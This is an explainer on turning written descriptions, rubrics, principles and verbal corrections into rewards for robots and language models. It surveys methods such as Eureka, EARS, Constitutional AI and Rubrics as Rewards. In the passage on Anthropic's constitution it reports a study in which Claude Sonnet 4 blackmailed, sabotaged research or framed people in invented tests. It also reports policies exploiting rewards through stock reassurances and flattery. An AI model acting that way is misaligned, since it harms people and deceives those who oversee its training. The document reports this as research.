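| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded no more often than Eureka, but its policies followed the instructions much more closely. Most of the gain came from the VLM's analysis of the videos. On two tasks that the researchers examined in detail, adding this analysis to a Eureka-style search raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

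RDA chooses its programs without a hand-written success test, which removes one of Eureka's main requirements. It relies instead on the judgement of a VLM, which tends to miss small details and to pass some failed attempts. Human ratings would have been more convincing than RDA's alignment score, because GPT-5 guided the search and another OpenAI model graded the results, so any mistakes the two models share would raise the score.

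RDA also had a version of the cabinet problem. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

### Wishes about order, and changes of mind

Some instructions are difficult to express in an ordinary reward program, which receives only the current state and action. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated household robot carry apples and eggs to a sink. They also wanted it never to carry the same kind of item twice in a row, and to avoid a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. The first instruction depends on what the robot did last and the second on what it is trying to do now, and the program receives neither piece of information.

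In Qian and colleagues' method, the language model writes two programs. The high-level program receives the previous subtask, the current state and the proposed next subtask, and rewards good choices of what to do next. The low-level program receives the state, the current subtask and the action, and rewards actions that carry out the subtask well. A separate policy learns from each reward. Qian and colleagues prove that the two rewards together can express some wishes that a single reward over states and actions cannot.

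They had GPT-4o write 24 candidates of each kind per setting. Among the candidates that still got the basic task done, these are the shares that also followed the extra wishes as well as possible:

| Setting | Wishes | Single reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | Alternate items; avoid the stool | 0% | 62.5% |
| Rescue robot | Finish one type of supply first; avoid hazards | 12.5% | 69.2% |
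| Salad-making | Chop in a given order | 10% | 92.9% |

The salad result is the most informative, because a single reward can express the chopping order. Only one candidate did so, since the code had to infer from coordinates which vegetable the robot was chopping. This became easy when the model could refer directly to a subtask called "chop onion". In the other two settings, part of the advantage comes from information the single reward lacked. Adding the previous and current subtasks to its variables would probably have narrowed the gap.

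In a study with 30 people, ratings of the rescue robot's order of work averaged 4.76 out of 5 with two-level rewards and 2.42 with single rewards. For chopping, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

People also change their minds and rarely phrase their wishes neatly. For *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues collected remarks from people who watched a simulated robot arm and said what they wanted next, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." Some remarks changed the task completely, and others made sense only alongside earlier ones. ROSETTA handles each remark in three steps. First, a model given pictures of the last attempt rewrites the remark as a clear goal, replacing "it" with "the ball", for example, and keeping earlier wishes that still apply. In a second request, a model divides the goal into stages. In a third, a model turns those stages into several versions of the reward code,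 and the person picks a favourite from videos of the trained policies.

Across 116 remarks, people were more satisfied with the new behaviour 86% of the time, and the policies achieved the goals in their own code 87% of the time. ROSETTA did better than Eureka and Text2Reward on remarks that changed the task. It had no advantage on remarks that only corrected a mistake, which the older methods were built to handle. Those methods had only one round here, though they normally use several.

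The second figure, 87%, shows only that the policies did what the code rewarded. Sometimes ROSETTA mostly ignored an unusually worded remark and returned nearly the same program as before, so the policy scored well without doing anything the person had asked for. A person could also prefer a policy that failed to reach the code's goal. One person asked the robot to push a ball to a spot beside a bin instead of lifting it. They chose a video of a weak push that never got the ball there over videos of policies that lifted the ball and placed it correctly. They cared more about the pushing than about the ball's final position, which the code had made the goal.

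### Comparing imagined outcomes

Most of these methods discover a bad reward by training on it. That is slow in a simulator and dangerous for a policy that sets insulin doses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, published in September 2026, propose a method called EARS that needs no attempts at all:

1. Two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the outcome and one a facilitator, discuss the task and its variables. They agree on a few measurable features, write code for each, and guess its lowest and highest likely total over an attempt.
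2. The computer invents outcomes by picking a random value for each feature within its range.
3. It selects a pair of outcomes about which the possible rewards still disagree. The two differ in at most two features, to make them easy to compare.
4. A language model reads a written description of what the person wants and says which outcome is better.
5. After many such answers, the computer finds weights for the features that agree with them.

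Suppose the features are hours of dangerously low blood sugar and the cost of treatment. Outcome A has 2 hours and costs $300, while outcome B has 5 hours and costs $100. If the description implies that A is better, avoiding three hours of low blood sugar must be worth more than $200, or about $67 per hour. Comparing another pair narrows the range further. The model never has to produce a numerical weight. RL-VLM-F uses comparisons for the same reason, and LILO, the study of optimisation from written feedback, also turns language into comparisons.

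The researchers tested EARS on insulin treatment, pandemic lockdowns and motorway traffic, with two hidden objectives for each. The alternative was to give the same description to a language model and ask for the reward code directly. The scores measure how well the resulting reward ranked 500 recorded attempts, where 1 is perfect agreement with the hidden objective and 0 is no relation. These are some of the results with descriptions of the kind a careful person might write:

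| Hidden objective | Reward code requested directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: reduce health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: reduce cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Lockdowns: strict and steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Traffic: speed alone | 0.94 | 0.95 |

EARS usually did better than the direct request, and its largest gain came on an objective where the direct request had done badly. The exception was traffic with a trade-off between speed and distance, where EARS's reward was no better than a random ranking. A more detailed description helped the direct request surprisingly little. On the first insulin objective, the direct request scored 0.16 with no description of the goal, 0.27 with a realistic one, and 0.21 with one based on the hidden reward's own code. Choosing the right features and weights may have been the main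 obstacle, since the wording evidently wasn't.

However, this requires many more requests to the language model, since it must label every pair. In related tests, where a formula supplied the answers, EARS used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons per reward.

Nobody trained a policy on these rewards, so the scores don't show whether a policy would exploit them. The 500 attempts came from policies trained on the hidden objective itself and may include few behaviours that a flawed reward would encourage. Tien and colleagues' experiments showed that a reward can rank recorded attempts well and still produce a bad policy.

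### What the code depends on

The methods differ in who or what decides whether a draft is good enough, and in how much training that takes:

| Method | What judges a draft | Policies trained for one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | The user, watching the robot | None (it uses a planner) |
| Text2Reward | A person, watching a video | 1 per round |
| Eureka | A success test written in advance | Up to 80 per search |
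| Wang and colleagues' revisions | Success rate and average reward in short trials | Up to 3 briefly, then 1 in full |
| RDA | A VLM, watching videos | 20 to 40 |
| ROSETTA | The user, choosing between videos | Up to 3 each time the model writes code |
| EARS | A language model, reading a description | None |

Reward code takes almost no compute to run once it is written. Lee and colleagues trained each tabletop policy for 50 million steps in 2,048 simulated copies of the scene at once. A VLM would be far too slow to score every step. Most of the compute used to write reward code therefore goes into training policies on drafts that the search then discards.

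The harder limitation is that code can only use the variables it receives. On a real robot, somebody has to build software that extracts them from camera images. Xie and colleagues used one program to outline each object and a depth camera to estimate its position, and Srivastava and colleagues tracked coloured cubes with a single camera. Both methods worked for a few blocks on a table. When variables are missing, a language model may invent them. Qian and colleagues found that programs for the single reward often referred to a nonexistent record of the last item delivered.

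If the plate robot's software tracks the plates and the arm but not the wine glasses, no reward code can penalise breaking a glass, even if the owner's description mentions the glasses. A written answer has hardly any variables that reward code can use, which is one reason developers who train language models on open-ended writing use rubrics instead.

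## How do written principles and rubrics become rewards for language models?

A large language model can often judge whether the advice in a medical answer is safe, which a program that counts words can't do. Developers therefore describe a good answer in writing and give the description, along with the answer being evaluated, to an LLM judge, a language model whose verdict becomes the reward. The description may be one sentence used for every question or twenty criteria written for a single question.

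### A prompt in place of a reward function

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) used GPT-3 as the entire reward function. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's account of the behaviour they wanted, a record of what the policy had just done, and a question asking whether the record matched the account. A small program turned the reply into a reward of 1 or 0.

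In one test, policies had to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a particular style, such as "stubborn" or "versatile". GPT-3 judged the style from a prompt containing three example negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation, but no definition of the style. Policies trained on GPT-3's judgments scored 80% on average for negotiating in the right style, compared with 84% for policies trained on the true reward. When the rewards came instead from a small network trained on the same three examples, without the explanations, policies scored 33%. The network needed hundreds more examples to judge negotiations as accurately as GPT-3.

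The explanations mattered a great deal. They gave the user's reasons, which a bare "no" or a preference comparison leaves out. In a simpler game, the policy had to accept or reject a share of some money, and GPT-3 had to work out which offers the user would refuse. It did this well from a single example with an explanation, but its accuracy fell by 32% on average without the explanation.

Ten people also tried the method with styles they chose themselves, including "polite" and "ambitious". They rated the resulting policies 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style, against 1.56 for policies trained on the same examples with the yes and no labels swapped. The swapped labels make this a weak baseline, but each person had to explain only three examples.

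### Sixteen principles for a chatbot

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used written principles to train a chat assistant not to give harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". First, a language model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to the principles, and the researchers trained the assistant on the rewritten versions. Reinforcement learning followed:

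1. The assistant writes two answers to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful one.
2. The computer picks one of the 16 principles at random and asks a judge which answer fits it better.
3. The computer records how probable the judge found each choice, for example 70% and 30%.
4. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the assistant on the reward model's scores.

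The principles affect the reward only through comparisons, much as the user's sentence does in RL-VLM-F. When the principles change, the judge must redo the comparisons but needs no further human labels.

Human raters found the new assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels about harm. The new assistants also almost never dodged sensitive questions. Part of this advantage probably arose because the raters had new instructions to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, whereas the people who supplied the older labels had often rewarded evasion.

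Bai and colleagues also wanted the goals of training to be readable, because nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of human choices add up to. Anyone can read a list of 16 principles and object to one. The researchers admitted that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc, and noted that principles containing so little information deserve careful study. With too much training, the assistant started adding stock reassurances to its answers, an early case of a policy exploiting a reward based on written principles.

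### How Anthropic and OpenAI use written principles

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude models write conversations that fit the document and rank possible responses by it. These rankings serve the same purpose as the comparisons of 2022, and Anthropic can train later models on both the conversations and the rankings.

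The constitution can also affect training without being turned into a reward. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models in invented situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of tests. The researchers then trained it on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude had written the advice, then rewritten it with the relevant part of the constitution to refer to. The rate was about 1% after this training, and 19% when the final rewriting step was left out.

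This was training by example, and Kutasov and colleagues say that fully aligning a frontier model will also require a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution. When they used an LLM judge to select training conversations in which the assistant behaved well, misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting with the scores of their ordinary preference-trained reward model worked even less well, probably because that model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations.

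OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), states that the company trains its models to follow the document's principles but that released models do not yet fully do so. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, while OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as mainly for people. It adds that no single training method covers everything in the Spec, and that the Spec omits training details.

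OpenAI's published work on turning written rules into rewards mostly concerns safety. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* introduced one method in 2024. As The Decoder explains it, a language model grades how well an answer follows each rule, and a formula combines the grades using weights fitted to a small set of examples. The total reward is this result plus a separate reward for helpfulness. In *Deliberative alignment*, published later that year, the reward model has access to the written safety policies when it scores an answer. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI penalised violations of its policies according to their severity and rewarded safe answers for being helpful.

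A model can violate a written principle if another reward encourages conflicting behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec forbids. OpenAI said the changes behind the update included an additional reward based on user feedback.

### A rubric for each question

Principles that cover every conversation can't mention the right dose of a particular drug. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from Scale AI, therefore gave every training question its own rubric. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

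r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The division keeps rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. If the rubric has only one criterion, such as "matches the known answer", the formula gives the all-or-nothing reward that developers already use for mathematics.

Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion by importance and gave the labels fixed weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake had a weight of 0.9. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean up a wine glass that has broken on the kitchen floor, and the rubric has four criteria:

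| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against picking up pieces with bare hands | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Says to keep children and pets away | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Says to wrap the pieces before throwing them away | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Uses fewer than 100 words | Optional | 0.3 | Met | Not met |

The weights add up to 2.7. Answer A scores 1.3/2.7 ≈ 0.48 and answer B scores 1.4/2.7 ≈ 0.52. B wins even though it fails the only essential criterion, because the two important ones together outweigh it. If the rubric's author makes wrapping the pieces optional, the total drops to 2.3. A then scores 1.3/2.3 ≈ 0.57 and B scores 1.0/2.3 ≈ 0.43, which reverses the ranking.

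In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm made those with above-average rewards more likely. Changing one label can therefore change which kind of answer the policy learns to give. Because the reward is a single number, different answers can also get the same reward. With the original weights, an answer that only warns about bare hands gets the same reward as a short answer that only says to wrap the pieces (0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0).

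The researchers also tried letting the judge weigh the criteria itself, by reading the whole rubric with its labels and giving the answer one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the formula, whose fixed weights the researchers called brittle. But it is harder to see why an answer got a 6 than to see which criteria it failed.

### Do rubrics beat a plain score?

The main experiments used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, usually with seven or eight criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses of the model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. One baseline asked the same judge for a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Over this baseline, the version in which the judge weighs the criteria had relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded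 with doctors' rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the improvement comes from:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
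| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Just showing the judge a good reference answer gave much of the improvement over a plain score. A rubric based on that answer added about four points. A rubric written without it gave almost the same result as the reference answer alone, although the paper describes the difference as significant.

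In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the medical test, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The science result is less open to this doubt because the test was multiple choice. In another test, dropping the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. This suggests that having enough criteria mattered more than labeling their importance.

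Gunjal and colleagues showed that a rubric helps a judge, but they did not test whether rubrics work better than a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Checklists against preference-trained reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes that comparison. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and turned each into a checklist of yes/no questions. For "Translate to Spanish", for example, one item asks whether the text is in Spanish and another whether the translation is complete. Training then went as follows:

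1. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.
2. The policy, a much smaller version of Qwen2.5, writes two answers to each instruction.
3. The large model scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the computer averages the scores.
4. Where a program can check an item exactly, such as whether the answer contains a given word, the computer averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score.
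5. The weighted average decides which answer is better. The computer keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and trains the policy directly on them, as PLARE does.

All the detail in the checklist is therefore reduced to a choice between two answers. The researchers could have a preference-trained reward model make that choice instead and leave most of the training unchanged, which makes the comparison clean. They tried two such models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and also tried the large model as a judge without a checklist.

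| What chose the better answer | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well answers meet the stated requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general quality by measuring how often a judge prefers the answers to another model's, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. The checklist was the only method that improved all four scores. But Skywork did better on both tests of general quality, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too strong. Checklists seem better at getting a model to follow every instruction, but preferences may still capture qualities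 that nobody put on the list.

The most useful control is the same large model judging without a checklist, which made the policy worse on every test in the table. In one example, it gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a jumble of words from several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. Skywork also gave the jumble a low score, but it gave only 33 and 8 to two good sentences containing the word "dense", while the checklist judge gave both 97.

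Skywork and ArmoRM were nevertheless better at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On the safety questions of a standard test, Skywork was right 93% of the time and the checklist method 71%. Accuracy on recorded choices was a poor guide to what a policy would learn, as Tien and colleagues had found with the feeding robot. The researchers say the checklist method is not a substitute for safety training. It also requires a lot of computation, since grading the answers took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

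OpenAI makes a similar comparison between rubrics and reward models trained on preferences. The reward models can learn unintended patterns from the labels, such as favouring flattery. A developer can read and edit a rubric, but usually checks it against only a small number of human preferences.

### The range of designs

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sort the methods by how closely the criteria depend on the question and on what the policy is doing:

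| Design | Source of the criteria | What the judge assesses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed principles | People, once for all questions | Which answer fits a principle better | Constitutional AI |
| Rubric for each question | A model or an expert | The whole answer | Rubrics as Rewards |
| Step-level criteria | The policy's written reasoning | Each step of the reasoning | RLCER |
| Evolving rubrics | A model that revises them during training | New answers from the changing policy | EvoLM |

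Fixed principles take the least effort, but they omit criteria specific to each question. Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list, with items such as "response contains correct information", worked worse than separate rubrics for each question. Step-level criteria give more frequent rewards, but someone has to decide what counts as a step. Evolving rubrics can be updated when the old criteria no longer suit an improved policy, but the new criteria may drift away from what people wanted.

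Rubrics can be useful even when a computer can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

Developers also combine rubrics with comparisons. In their survey, Shan and Shao describe a speech model, Step-Audio-R1.5, whose developers use rubrics for content and for staying in character, but ordinary comparisons for tone and naturalness. People can hear a natural tone more easily than they can define one. Shan and Shao also find rubric-like criteria in technical reports on training large models such as Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports document these criteria only in part.

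### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write rubrics, but only slowly. Clinicians had to write 48,000 criteria for HealthBench alone. In the smaller medical experiment, a policy trained on rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer scored about as well as one trained on human-written rubrics (35.9% against 34.8%). When the model wrote rubrics without the reference, the score dropped to 32.0%. Gunjal and colleagues had six models, including the one behind the 35.9% result, write rubrics without reference answers, and the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. The models mainly lacked the subject knowledge in the expert's answer.

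They were also poor at predicting mistakes. Removing the criteria about common errors left the score unchanged at 37.2%. A model working from the question alone lacks a doctor's knowledge of which errors patients and students make.

Model-written rubrics can also reproduce errors in the question, as one of the published science rubrics does. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. From this, the model produced seven criteria, including one with a weight of 4 out of 5 for explaining how "immulcifiers" could change solubility. A chemist would probably have corrected the question, but this rubric rewards the policy for treating the term as real.

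A user's instruction also contains criteria, but when a model turned one directly into a checklist, the checklist tended to repeat the instruction. The checklist researchers got better results by first collecting answers of varying quality from four small models, then asking the large model to list every way an answer could fail. Policies trained on these checklists met all the requirements of a FollowBench instruction 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for policies trained on the direct checklists. Bad answers help a model identify requirements that the user took for granted, but they can't reveal a private preference, such as an owner's attachment to a particular set of wine glasses.

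### When the judge has to decide

A vague criterion leaves part of the decision to the judge. If the only criterion in the broken-glass rubric had been that the advice be safe, one judge might have failed answer B because it didn't mention bare hands, and another might have passed it because it mentioned the children. The policy would have learned one of these standards without anyone having chosen it. OpenAI argues similarly in its 2026 account of the Model Spec that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate where the boundaries lie, and the model would decide all of them.

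More capable judges won't remove this difficulty, because much of it comes from disagreement about values. Shan and Shao report that judges agree only moderately with people on broad qualities such as helpfulness (Kendall's τ of 0.3 to 0.4), even when the rubric describes each level of performance. Judgements also vary between languages, partly because a criterion such as "respectful" calls for different behaviour in Japanese and English.

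Even a long and careful document can be hard for a judge to apply. In one of OpenAI's tests of the Model Spec, a developer has told a chatbot to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three to choose from. The Spec should in theory be enough to settle which instruction counts, but OpenAI found that its grader was more accurate when it also had a short note for each prompt, written or checked by a person. The note for this prompt states that only a single haiku complies.

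Specific criteria can reward wrong answers or penalize defensible ones. Shan and Shao describe how criteria in EvoLM changed during training from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to ones like "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". A judge can apply the second kind without knowing any mathematics, but if the answer isn't 144, the policy is rewarded for getting it wrong. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics requires the answer to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, because the reference answer did. A doctor who recommended a different but defensible dose would lose 5 of the 22 available points.

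## How can corrections and reasons given in words reveal the reward someone has in mind?

Most of what people say to a machine is less complete than a rubric. Someone who tells a robot "not so close" is reacting to one attempt and leaves most of their wishes unspoken. Several research groups therefore treat a remark as evidence about the reward the speaker has in mind. They raise the probability of rewards that would have made the remark a sensible thing to say.

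### Why that remark?

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight," when that flight is also the expensive one. The choice alone doesn't show whether the customer likes JetBlue or expensive flights, but saying "JetBlue" when they could have said "the expensive flight" suggests that they like JetBlue.

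Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

P(reward | remark) ∝ P(remark | reward) × P(reward)

P(reward) is how likely each candidate reward seemed beforehand, and P(remark | reward) is a model of how people talk. Lin and colleagues assume that people have two aims, which are to get the right flight now and to describe their taste for future bookings. Their model mixes the two:

P(remark | reward) = α × P(remark, if picking out a flight) + (1 − α) × P(remark, if describing a taste)

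Suppose α is 0.5, as in their experiments, and the choice is between a JetBlue flight for $400 and a Delta flight for $150. The assistant considers three tastes equally likely. The numbers here are invented, and they give the chance that each customer would say "the JetBlue flight":

| Customer's taste | If picking out a flight | If describing a taste | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
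| Likes expensive flights | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Likes cheap flights | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The first two customers both want the $400 flight, and either "JetBlue" or "expensive" would identify it. The mixtures add up to 1, so they are also the assistant's new beliefs: 70% for a taste for JetBlue, 27.5% for expensive flights and 2.5% for cheap ones. If JetBlue has the cheap flight the following week and the customer uses the same words, the last two mixtures swap places. Multiplying the two weeks' mixtures together then raises the probability of a taste for JetBlue to 97%.

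To test the method, the researchers paired people up to play a booking game. One player had a hidden reward over eight features of a flight and described the flight they wanted, and the other tried to book it. The model then read the descriptions and picked the best flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. It was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A version that used only the words was right 57.8% of the time, and one that used only the chosen flights was right 52.8% of the time.

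Combining the two is thus only slightly better than using words alone, but they help at different times. Words were most useful early on, because people first mention what they care about most. After that they tend to repeat themselves, while each new choice of flight gives some information about all eight features.

### Praise, orders and descriptions

People who teach a learner do more than name features. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot around to collect coloured shapes. The other player knew what each shape was worth and could send any message between rounds. The researchers sorted the messages into three kinds and linked each kind to different features:

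| Kind of message | Example | Features it counts for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or criticism | "Keep it up excellent" | Those of the objects the robot just collected |
| What it should have done | "Top left would have been better" | Those of the objects in that corner |
| Description | "I think Yellow is bad" | The one it names |

Software gives each message a sentiment score, such as +17 for the praise above and −16 for the remark about yellow. The learner then uses linear regression to find feature weights that explain the scores. If the robot collected three pink squares and a blue circle before the praise, pink squares get most of the credit.

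A literal version of this learner averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score over ten rounds with live human teachers. A second version also treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as a recommendation, and gradually lowered the weights of features that nobody mentioned. It averaged 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who could also see their score. So what people leave out is informative too, at least in a game with nine kinds of object and a hand-made list of words for them.

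When the researchers replayed recorded messages of a single kind to the better learner, it did best with descriptions, reaching 58.2%, compared with 50.4% for praise and criticism and 31.7% for messages about what it should have done. The human teachers mostly began with descriptions and moved on to praise as the learner improved.

Why would anyone give an order, if descriptions teach more? In a later study, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, argue that it depends on how long the listener will have to manage alone. They model a speaker who chooses the remark with the highest value of

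(1/H) × reward from the next choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from later choices

where H is the number of choices the listener will make. A guide standing beside a mushroom picker (H = 1) does best to say "take the spotted red one". A guide who is about to leave does better to explain which colours are good, even if none of those mushrooms is in sight.

In an experiment, 99 people advised imaginary tourists about mushrooms. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions to those who would visit more. A listener can therefore take an instruction as a sign that the speaker means only the present case. After a single remark, a listener that inferred both the reward and the number of choices the speaker had in mind earned 0.94 per later choice, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the words literally. Listeners that assumed a fixed number of choices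 earned 0.83 and 0.91.

The gain depends on a good model of the speaker, and even here the model was partly wrong. It predicted that people would exaggerate when this helped the tourist, for example by calling a fairly good feature very good, but they usually told the truth.

### "Farther from the stove" as a direction

These early learners relied on a short list of features chosen in advance. Yang and colleagues instead trained a neural network to learn what remarks such as "move farther from the stove" refer to. They started with pairs of recorded attempts and labeled each pair with a sentence describing how the second attempt differs from the first. The sentence only describes the difference, so "move faster" can label a pair even if nobody wants a faster robot.

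One network turns each attempt into a vector φ, and a language model turns the sentence into a vector ψ. Training minimises the alignment loss

−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This loss is small when the step from attempt A to attempt B points in the same direction as the sentence's vector, ψ. For example, if ψ for "move farther from the stove" is (1, 0), and A and B have the vectors (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5), then the step from A to B is (0.6, 0). Its dot product with ψ is 0.6, and the loss is 0.44. If the attempts were in the wrong order, the loss would be 1.04. After training on many pairs, the same sentence should correspond to the same direction of change from any starting attempt.

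The robot can then learn one person's reward:

1. The robot shows the person a single attempt, with vector φ.
2. The person types a remark, with vector ψ.
3. The computer adds the two. The result, φ + ψ, stands for an imagined attempt that is like the original but farther from the stove.
4. A reward model learns to score the imagined attempt above the original, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. The reward model also learns to score it above other imagined attempts, which the computer makes by adding remarks the person could have made but didn't, such as "move faster".

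Step 4 extracts no more than a comparison would, at most one bit of information. Step 5 uses the person's choice of this remark over the others. With eight equally likely remarks, that choice could carry up to three bits. In simulation, the two steps together worked better than either alone.

Step 5 makes the reasonable but not always true assumption that people mention whatever would improve the attempt most. If the plate robot's owner complains about speed because the arm has just startled them, the reward model will learn that slowing down matters more than keeping clear of the wine glasses. The method also has trouble telling "a bit farther" from "much farther", because training keeps every sentence's vector close to length 1 and the two phrases therefore produce steps of about the same size.

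Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries by typing remarks and 20 by choosing between two attempts, and half started with each method. Survey scores were 23.9% higher on average for the language method. People also spent 11.3% less time per query with it, including typing, probably because they watched one attempt instead of two.

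| Found the method satisfactory for | Typed remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Thinking of something to say is evidently more work than pressing a button. Progress was also uneven, as the average rating of the robot's best attempt dropped between the fifth and tenth remarks, though this may be chance, given so few people.

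The robot could reliably interpret only remarks about things covered in its training data. Before the study, the researchers had recorded 321 attempts in that kitchen and paired them with 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon.

### A reason attached to a choice

People can also keep the convenient button and add a reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem like that of Tien and colleagues' feeding robot. Suppose a robot has to fetch a box large enough for some toys. Every comparison sets a large red box against a small blue one, and the person always picks the large one. A reward model that uses only colour will predict every choice correctly, but it will later give a small red box a higher reward than a large blue one.

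Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason "because the box is larger" to separate size from colour. It turns the attempt into a vector φ and the reason into a vector ψ, then splits φ into a part that lies along ψ and a remainder:

φ_along = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_along

The reward is the dot product of φ with a vector θ for the task description, so the reward splits into the same two parts. Training penalises the model if the part along the reason fails to predict the person's choice. In the strict version, it also penalises the model if the remaining part differs between the two attempts. A further penalty stops the part along the reason from making up the whole reward.

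Take ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the model has learned to register only colour, in the second number:

| What the model registers | Large red box | Small blue box | Ordinary penalty | Reason penalty | Remainder penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, in the second number | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0.18 | 0.69 | 2.56 |
| Size, in the first number | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |

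Ordinary comparison training slightly favours the colour model. The reason penalty scores that model's prediction as 50/50, because the boxes don't differ along ψ. The remainder penalty is the square of the 1.6-point difference in reward that colour produces.

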